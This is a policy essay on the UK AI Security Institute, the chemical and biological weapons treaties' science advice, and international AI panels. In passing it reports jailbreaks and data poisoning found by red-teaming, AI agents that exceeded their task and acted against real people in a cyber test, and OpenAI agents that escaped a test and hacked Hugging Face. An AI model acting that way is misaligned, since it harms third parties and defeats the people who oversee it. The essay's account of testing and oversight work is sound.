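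The AI Security Institute also has resources that are hard to find outside AI companies. It tells applicants that it can "operate like a startup" within government, with large amounts of computing power and priority access to the best models. Its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Researchers can also publish, which helps anyone who may later want a university job. In 2025 the institute's staff published a study in *Science* on how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants. They have less freedom to publish what they learn from a company's unreleased model, because the company could refuse access next time. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes a parliamentary hearing in which Byrne, a member of Parliament, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about the company. He didn't name the evaluator,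 but any tester who relies on a company's permission could face the same problem.

In its July 2026 annual report, DSIT (2026) said the institute had over 100 technical staff, about seven times the size of the original taskforce. The department has set aside £240 million for the institute over the four years from 2026–27, or £60 million a year. That is about 0.4% of the department's research budget, yet Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

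The institute has clearly brought scientists into government, but it is less clear how many of them would otherwise have ignored the risks. Someone who leaves a company's safety team to join the institute already cared about safety, and the move takes expertise away from the company. The move may still be worthwhile, because the company had many such people and the government had almost none.

### From a test to a decision

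The institute's results can influence decisions at several points:

1. A developer gives the institute access to a model before release, under a voluntary agreement.
2. Researchers measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry. They also try to get past its safeguards.
3. They tell the developer about any flaws and recommend ways to reduce the risk.
4. They brief officials and national security agencies, and run exercises on how to respond to new capabilities.
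5. They publish some of the findings.

The developer still decides whether to fix a flaw and when to release the model. Ministers can ask a company to wait, but the institute can't order it to.

The institute's most visible publication is the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which covers two years of testing. According to the UK government, the report found that the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would become eight times as long in the two years that a law might take to pass. The report also found that AI was helping non-experts do laboratory work that they could not have done before.

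Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute's findings a direct route to the prime minister. But the adviser's job also covered economic growth, and a minister credited Leung with establishing zones for AI investment. She was therefore helping both to assess the dangers of AI and to expand the industry. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes her departure from both full-time jobs to personal circumstances.

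### Flaws found and fixed

The institute's best evidence that it reduces risk comes from red-teaming, which means testing safeguards by trying to defeat them. In 2025 its researchers red-teamed the biological safeguards of models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. Beaumont reports that the work led to fixes.

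The institute and Anthropic also studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a hidden behaviour in a model by tampering with its training data, and found that even tiny changes to the data could have an effect. Another exercise, with the company Grey Swan, found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That number probably counts individual successful attacks, so it isn't a good basis for comparing the security of agents with that of the biological safeguards.

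After a fix, testers can repeat an attack to see whether it still works, so the evidence is stronger than for most attempts to prevent a catastrophe, as it was for the repaired DNA-screening software. But testers who find dozens of flaws don't know how many they missed. Most of the claims also come from people with a stake in the institute's success. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister reports that testing has found many vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective", but they rely on DSIT's annual report for their statement about vulnerabilities.

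The benefit may also be temporary. The institute compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the same is true of biology, repairing a safeguard on a closed model would delay a malicious user by only a few months, until an open model could give similar help. That delay is still useful if the government uses it to work on other defences, such as screening DNA orders.

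### The spread of Inspect

The institute also gains influence by giving away Inspect, its open-source program for testing AI models. Governments, companies and academics around the world now use Inspect and related tools, according to Beaumont, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national safety institutes have adopted it. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help.

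Shared software makes it easier for one laboratory to repeat another's test, much as the Group of Scientific Experts' common data formats let seismologists in rival countries compare their recordings. It also lets a new institute start testing without writing its own tools. People could keep using Inspect even if the British institute lost its staff or its access to models.

Adoption only measures participation, though. A laboratory can run Inspect on a model and ignore the result, or use it for tests unrelated to catastrophe. If most evaluators rely on the same tests, they may also all miss the same danger.

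### The letter to the prime minister

In a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, the institute's two directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They thought, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities might outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (reported in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

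Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it that afternoon. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what he announced:

- a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair
- a proposed international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027
- four principles for that agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good
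- a request that the institute publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting

Researchers' advice rarely gets such a quick and public response from a head of government. But the letter can't have caused the whole response. It reached Burnham the day before the hearing, and he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. Byrne's committee had published many of the same principles two weeks earlier. A cyberattack had just disrupted the pensions ministry, and Burnham said that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined.

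Burnham credited the institute, along with conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The institute's earlier briefings may have influenced him more than the letter. The letter was probably most useful as support for a decision he had nearly made, which Crowley and colleagues would call tactical use. That isn't necessarily a misuse of the evidence, since the directors had stated their uncertainty plainly and Burnham read that part aloud too.

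His announcement was also mostly a plan. The committee does change how the government works, but the compact doesn't exist yet and the principles don't bind any company.

### The 17 days without access

Two months earlier, the institute had lost its early access to the most important American models. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the official explanation that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. An official added that this was the policy "because they're American companies".

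The request followed months of growing American control over access to frontier models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported in July that the administration was deciding which organisations could use certain frontier models from the two companies. The administration had blocked two of Anthropic's models in June and restored access only after weeks of negotiation. The White House called the companies' participation voluntary.

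On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its request to withhold models from the institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The 17 days usually given for the institute's loss of access is the time between the two newspaper reports. The loss probably began earlier, because Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model.

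Even a short gap matters if a company releases a model during it or just before it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and that the request applied to these models. The institute could still test them later, but any flaw it found would already be in a product the public was using.

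The American reason had some basis, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to share before anyone has fixed the flaws it can find. But the British institute was also trying to find such dangers, and delaying one group of testers leaves everyone less time to prepare.

### The American counterpart

The United States has a similar testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had updated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that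 officials were not blocking releases. The centre therefore depends on voluntary cooperation, as the British institute does, though the US government has far more influence over the companies.

The White House has more of that influence than the centre does. Gizmodo describes an executive order that made a new group responsible for testing, which some officials believed the centre was already doing. The centre expected to keep evaluating models, but it was unclear whether it could still share the results with the public. A week earlier, OpenAI had called for a stronger centre. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would keep its framework for vetting frontier models secret from all but the companies that might take part.

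The two bodies' staffing is harder to compare. The centre's parent agency has shrunk since January 2025, while the British institute has grown, but the centre's staffing may not have followed the agency's.

The British institute has had steadier political support. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, founded it, and Burnham, from the Labour Party, praised him for that and called the institute "a global asset". But it is an office inside a department. Ministers changed its name and emphasis in 2025, and a future government could cut its budget or stop it from publishing.

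### Testers and the companies they test

The institute needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build those models. Former employees know where to look for flaws and whom to call about them. They may also have friends at the company, or hope to return to a better-paid job there when a two-year appointment ends, and so might hesitate to embarrass it.

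The best-known recent dispute about such moves concerns ARIA, a government research funder. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company.

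The same question applies to the institute, whose staff see several rival companies' unreleased models. A waiting period before staff could join a developer would reduce the danger but make the institute less attractive to the people it most wants to hire. Publishing which companies staff have worked for, and keeping them off tests of a recent employer's models, would deter fewer recruits.

Outsiders also have reason to check how safely the AI Security Institute works. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that AI agents went beyond their task and acted against real people during one of the institute's cyber tests. The institute then paused its riskiest tests and strengthened its security before resuming most of them.

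### Whether to give the institute legal powers

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. The reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), emphasised the institute's scientific research. A year later the institute still had no such powers.

Pressure for a change grew in 2026. That July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Onwurah asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough and whether it was considering new legal requirements.

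Voluntary testing has the same weakness as voluntary DNA screening. The companies that cooperate may be the ones that take safety most seriously, and a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline. The institute may also soften its public statements so that companies invite it back, even if its private advice is blunt. A legal right to test would remove much of that pressure. A law could also protect the institute's budget and its freedom to publish, making it harder for a minister to do what the White House did to the American centre.

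The main argument against giving the institute legal powers over companies is that they may now share more than a law would require. Google DeepMind has agreed to share data and publish research jointly with the institute. Beaumont believes developers keep cooperating because the tests are rigorous and useful to them. If the institute could punish companies, their lawyers might insist on handing over only the legal minimum. The institute would also need inspectors, formal procedures and a way to handle appeals, and the researchers it hired for technical work might leave.

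Parliament could avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to provide access and giving enforcement to a separate regulator. The institute would measure and report, and the regulator would decide what to do. The test-ban treaty separates measurement from judgment in a similar way. Companies would still know that a bad result could lead to a penalty, so the institute would lose some of their goodwill.

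A British law would also have limited reach. If the White House told an American company to withhold a model and British law required the company to hand it over, the company would probably obey the White House. It could avoid breaking British law by delaying the model's release in Britain, but the delay would protect few people from a cyberattack launched from abroad.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access. It could help British companies that test AI systems to become trusted suppliers, for example by setting requirements that an accreditation body would check. It could also research ways to verify claims about AI systems and to trace what AI agents do. They think the institute is well placed to be an honest broker because neither of the AI superpowers created it. They also warn against giving its technical staff too many jobs.

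These would be useful, but they can't replace early testing, because a dangerous capability is easiest to contain before release. A legal duty would help most with a company that wants British customers and has no instructions from its own government. Britain would need an agreement with the United States to prevent another gap like the one in September.

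## Scientific panels for weapons treaties and for AI

The AI Security Institute advises one government, but the members of a treaty need scientific advice that all of them can use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a standing Scientific Advisory Board. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no such body, although governments have been proposing one since 1980.

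### How the chemical board works

The board is part of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), member states nominate experts, and the Director-General picks 25 of them after consulting governments. The members come from universities, research institutes, chemical companies and defence organisations. They serve as individuals for three-year terms, with no more than two terms in a row.

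Most questions reach the board through the Director-General, who can put any relevant item on its agenda. The Director-General can also call extra meetings, including when governments ask for one. The board meets in private, adopts its report by consensus and sends it to the Director-General, who advises the member states. If members can't agree on the conclusions, the report has to reflect the minority's view. For a narrower question, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group with a deadline. The board may comment on the group's report but must attach that report, unchanged, to its own.

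A government can therefore nominate a scientist, but it can't appoint one or edit the board's report. This protection is incomplete, because an expert who works for a defence ministry may not feel free to contradict the ministry. Closed meetings help members speak frankly, though outsiders can't tell whether they do.

### From a finding to a vote

The chemical treaty forbids the use of toxic chemicals as weapons but lets police use some of them for law enforcement, such as tear gas, which briefly irritates the eyes and airways. Some governments were also interested in chemicals that act on the central nervous system and can knock people out. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of drugs related to the painkiller fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. The following year the International Committee of the Red Cross told the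 treaty's members that it was alarmed by police and military interest in such chemicals, in a statement that Dando (2020) reproduces.

The board advised that these chemicals can have "a very low safety margin" as an aerosol, because an aerosol spreads unevenly, people respond differently to the same dose, and the user needs the drug to act fast. In a theatre, a dose strong enough to quickly subdue a resistant person far from the vent could kill a sensitive person next to it. The board also found that these chemicals do not meet the treaty's definition of a riot control agent.

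By 2018 the board considered the technical discussion "exhausted". In its summary for that year's review conference, it saw no value in returning to the subject because the facts had not changed since it first considered them. It did recommend that OPCW staff prepare to investigate an alleged attack with such chemicals.

Governments took three more years to act. In October 2019 the United States, Australia, Switzerland and 19 other co-sponsors proposed that members settle the legal question. The treaty's Executive Council recommended a text in March 2021, and the full conference adopted it on 1 December. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) records the decision that aerosolised use of these chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". It quotes the board's findings on the safety margin and on past deaths, and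 requires the Director-General to have the board keep reviewing the science. The board was still considering these chemicals the next year, according to OPCW (2022).

This is an unusually clear path from scientific advice to a decision, but the advice can't explain the timing, because the science had been settled for years. The US State Department gives a political reason in a treaty compliance report, which describes the American-led effort as partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. The board gave governments that already wanted a rule a technical basis that was hard to dispute.

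The vote was 85 to 10, with Russia among those against. Alexander Shulgin, its envoy, complained that the decision did not say which chemicals it covered. He told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that about 10,000 such substances exist and that people use them in farming and medicine. This objection is weak because the decision applies only to aerosols for law enforcement and expressly leaves other permitted uses alone. A more serious limitation is that the 85 supporters were fewer than half of the treaty's 193 members, and a government that voted no may keep its own interpretation of the treaty. Scientists took part and policy changed, but the change may have done least to restrain the countries that prompted it.

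### Biological proposals since 1980

The Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation like the OPCW and no system for checking compliance. A small office in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, helps the treaty's members. They hold a review conference about every five years, which the treaty requires to take account of new science, and in recent years they also held annual expert meetings on the subject. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) lists complaints that governments fixed the topics of those meetings up to five years ahead, that non-specialists did too much of the talking, and that specific questions went unanswered.

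Meanwhile, the number of authors publishing academic articles on biotechnology rose from 664 in 31 countries in 1990 to 14,652 in 113 countries in 2018, by Revill and colleagues' count.

Argentina proposed a system of periodic scientific evaluation in 1980. The Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany suggested a group of scientific experts in 1986. The European Union suggested an advisory panel in 2001, and twelve Latin American states suggested a looser arrangement in 2006. Russia proposed a scientific advisory committee in 2016, and Germany, with the Netherlands and Sweden, proposed an expert forum in 2019.

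Governments that wanted scientific advice disagreed about who should give it. A small committee can work in depth and more easily maintain its expertise, but most countries would have nobody on it. An open body would let every member take part, though it may turn into another diplomatic meeting. When Revill and colleagues surveyed the treaty's 183 members, 42 replied. Of these, 39 considered a review mechanism important or essential, 23 preferred limited participation and 12 preferred some form of open participation. Those who replied may have been the most interested, so the result can't show how much support there was among all 183.

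The few doubters saw no justification for a scientific body while the treaty had no verification, or before it had a mechanism for international cooperation in biology. Many developing countries care a great deal about this cooperation, which Article X of the treaty promises them. In the survey, 16 of 17 respondents from the non-aligned group thought a science mechanism should address cooperation, compared with 7 of 16 from the Western group. A scientific board could therefore become a bargaining chip in a dispute over trade and aid.

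### The hybrid design and its obstacles

In 2022 the treaty's members agreed to develop two mechanisms, one for science and one for cooperation, and set up a working group to design them. Richard Guthrie, who writes detailed accounts of the treaty's meetings, reports in CBW Events (2024) that by August 2024 most delegates who expressed a preference accepted a hybrid of the two scientific models.

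BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) describes how the hybrid would work:

1. Governments choose broad themes at a review conference, by consensus. Their annual meeting can assign narrower topics.
2. A Review Group, to which every member state may send one expert, surveys the topics.
3. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts studies the same topics in more depth and writes findings and recommendations.
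4. A temporary group of up to 15 people, including outside experts, can examine a question that needs specialist knowledge.
5. Governments decide what to do, since the mechanism is purely advisory.

Much of the text on the committee follows the chemical board's rules almost word for word, including the number of members and the recording of minority views, which meant that a lone expert could not suppress a finding. But the biological treaty, unlike the chemical one, has no Director-General to choose the experts. The draft gave that job to the review conference, which works by consensus, so a single government could hold up the whole list. Any government could also stop a temporary group by objecting before a deadline, which would prevent the question from being studied.

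The proposal is modest, with the two main bodies meeting for ten days a year in total and three extra staff supporting them. It nearly succeeded in December 2024, when the chair, the Brazilian diplomat Frederico Meyer, wanted to recommend a special conference to set up both mechanisms quickly. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records that one member objected, and CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) makes clear that it was Russia. Russia argued that the group first had to finish its whole agenda, including verification. Meyer angrily told delegates that the mechanisms would then "at best" be "born old".

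Russia did not oppose scientific advice itself, and that same month it again promoted its own plan for an advisory committee (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024). Holding back the popular parts of a package gives a government leverage over the rest, although Russia could also argue that members had agreed to treat the issues together.

Talks resumed in August 2025, and the December session ended with about half the text agreed. In February 2026 delegates spent much of their time on the scientific mechanism. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that many wanted the experts to be balanced by region and gender, while the United States wanted to delete any reference to either. Guthrie noticed that many speakers had no experience of scientific advice. His next report, CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*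 (2026), offers one reason. Before 2022 people had worked hard to teach diplomats how such advice works, but postings rotate, and perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still at the talks.

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure overstates how close they were to a deal, because every agreed paragraph depends on agreement on the whole document. They had settled that the scientists would report through a review every year and a compilation every five years. The remaining disputes, few of them about science, concerned trade restrictions, verification, the powers of the annual meeting, and how far one country should be able to block action. Iran and Russia had raised most of the recent objections. Only the United States declined to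 join a consensus on the geographical representation of experts.

The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on the 11th. In a video message on the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess new science, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. Any agreement would go to a review conference in 2027. If that conference only started another process, the scientists might have to wait until the following one, in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the whole effort "risks imploding".

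Much of the difference between the two treaties comes from their rules. The chemical treaty's members could adopt the 2021 decision despite ten objections, whereas one objection was enough to stop the biological mechanisms in 2024. The biological treaty's rules also allow voting, but its members have never voted, and most are wary of starting because they might be in the minority next time. The test-ban experts also worked among rival governments, but they only had to design a network.

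### The International AI Safety Report

AI has no treaty comparable to either convention, but governments have set up two international sources of scientific advice. The older is the International AI Safety Report, which originated at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. After the summit, the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition, with contributions from 96 experts, in January 2025. A second, with more than 100 contributors, followed in February 2026.

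The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can reduce them, but it doesn't recommend policies. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel for the first edition. The panel commented on drafts, but Bengio and the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so the report still relies on one government for much of its support. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

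When experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion. The first edition explained that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI systems, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This is more honest than a compromise that nobody believes. But "some" could mean two people or half the field, and a minister deciding how much to spend on the problem would want to know how many experts hold each view.

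Governments quoted the board's findings in the 2021 chemical decision itself, but they do not seem to have quoted Bengio's report in any comparable rule. The closest the report has come to a traceable effect may be in California, where experts advising the governor cited it in a 2025 study of frontier AI policy. Legislators drew on that study for a law, signed in September 2025, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. However, the experts cited many other sources, and California might well have passed the law without the report.

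Bengio also helped lead the drafting of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. He probably brought some of the knowledge in the report to the code. If so, the report's main influence may come from what its writers learn and whom they meet, which would be very hard to measure.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates who answered an open call, and the Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff can't serve, and members have to disclose conflicts of interest. Two co-chairs lead the panel, one from a developed country and one from a developing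 country.

These rules give governments less control over nominations than either weapons treaty does, since a scientist doesn't need a government's support to apply. Governments still had the final vote, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role.

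Because the vote didn't require consensus, the Assembly could appoint these 40 people over American objections. But most of the leading AI companies are American, and the panel can't make them share anything. It may end up with the widest political support but the least access to unpublished evidence.

The panel is to produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The first was due at a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026, about five months after the panel's 40 members were appointed. Most of them had not worked together before, and in so little time they could hardly do more than summarize existing research. It is also too early to expect laws based largely on the panel's work. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, including weapons, which are one way AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

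### Who chooses, and whether to recommend

| Body | Who chooses the experts | May it recommend policies? | Regular output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons board | Director-General, from government nominees | Yes | Annual report; larger review for each review conference |
| Proposed biological committee | Review conference, from government nominees (2025 draft) | Yes | Annual report; compilation every five years |
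| International AI Safety Report | The chair and his team; governments nominate an advisory panel | No | Roughly annual edition, with shorter updates |
| UN panel on AI | Secretary-General, after an open call; General Assembly appoints | No | Annual report |

Officials are more likely to read a panel's advice if their government nominated one of its members. Government nomination also helps scientists from countries without large AI companies to take part. But governments may nominate loyal officials, a risk the chemical board reduces by leaving the choice of members to someone who works for the whole organisation. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that speakers at a workshop on the biological mechanism thought the chemical board was more independent and legitimate because its members serve in a personal capacity and are informally balanced by region. An independent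 chair like Bengio can move faster and write more bluntly, but the work then depends heavily on one person's judgement and reputation.

A ban on recommendations may matter less than it seems. The 2021 chemical decision quoted the board's findings on safety margins and past deaths, which were enough to support a rule. Revill and colleagues found that 32 of the 42 governments they surveyed wanted the biological body to make recommendations, but also point out that scientists may not know the political context well enough to make good ones. A panel that reports only findings also gives its opponents less to attack. In Pielke's terms, it can be a science arbiter, but it can't be an honest broker unless it sets out the policies governments could choose from.

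Such a ban can make a finding too general to use. A minister who reads that "current safeguards have limitations" still doesn't know what to do about them. A panel could avoid both problems by comparing the likely effects of several policies without choosing one. For instance, it could estimate what a legal right to test models before release would detect that voluntary testing misses.

Critics of scientific panels also question the idea that governments ask, experts answer and policy follows. In his February 2026 reflections, Guthrie argues that the wording of a question can largely shape the answer, and that experts may know something important that nobody thought to ask about. This happened with mirror life. The chemical board can raise developments itself in its regular reviews, and a panel on AI needs the same freedom even more. UNIDIR's speakers said that scientific advice has an effect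 only after someone has translated it for diplomats, which suggests that a short briefing may have more effect than a report of several hundred pages.

### A yearly report on a fast technology

An annual report suits a subject in which the facts change slowly. The chemical board's advice on nerve-acting aerosols was as good in 2021 as it had been years earlier, so the delay did not make it wrong. AI changes much faster. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 2.8 times as long between annual reports (2^(12/8)) and about 23 times as long over the three-year term of a UN panel member.

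Bengio's team responded by publishing two shorter updates in late 2025, on new capabilities and on safeguards. The UN panel may also issue briefs on particular subjects. Frequent updates leave less time for review and are more likely to include results that later turn out to be wrong. The best compromise is probably to update the measurements often and revise the overall judgements once a year. This won't help much if governments take three years to act on a finding, as they did after the chemical board's 2018 report.

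### The call for a stronger body

In 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, joined him and others in a letter asking for a stronger international body on AI. The weapons treaties suggest that such a body would need a way to act on scientific advice. The chemical board is useful partly because it belongs to an organisation whose members can vote on a rule and whose inspectors can investigate a breach. The AI panels have no such organisation, so if they report that a model is dangerous, nobody is obliged to meet and decide how to respond.

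Both AI panels also have limited access to evidence. They rely mainly on published research and on what companies choose to reveal, and even the British institute briefly lost early access to important American models in September 2026. An international body with a legal right to test models would know much more, but it would need the consent of the United States, which voted against a panel that can only write reports, and of China, where developers build many of the best open-weight models. Companies would worry that rivals might learn their secrets, and governments would worry about sharing models that are good at finding weaknesses in software.

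Nearly everyone in the biological weapons talks said they wanted scientific advice, and they might have had it years ago if governments had not tied it to verification, trade and aid. Supporters of a stronger AI body could make the same mistake by folding the existing panels into a negotiation over inspections. If the panels stayed separate, they could keep publishing while governments argue, but governments would have one less reason to finish the harder negotiation.
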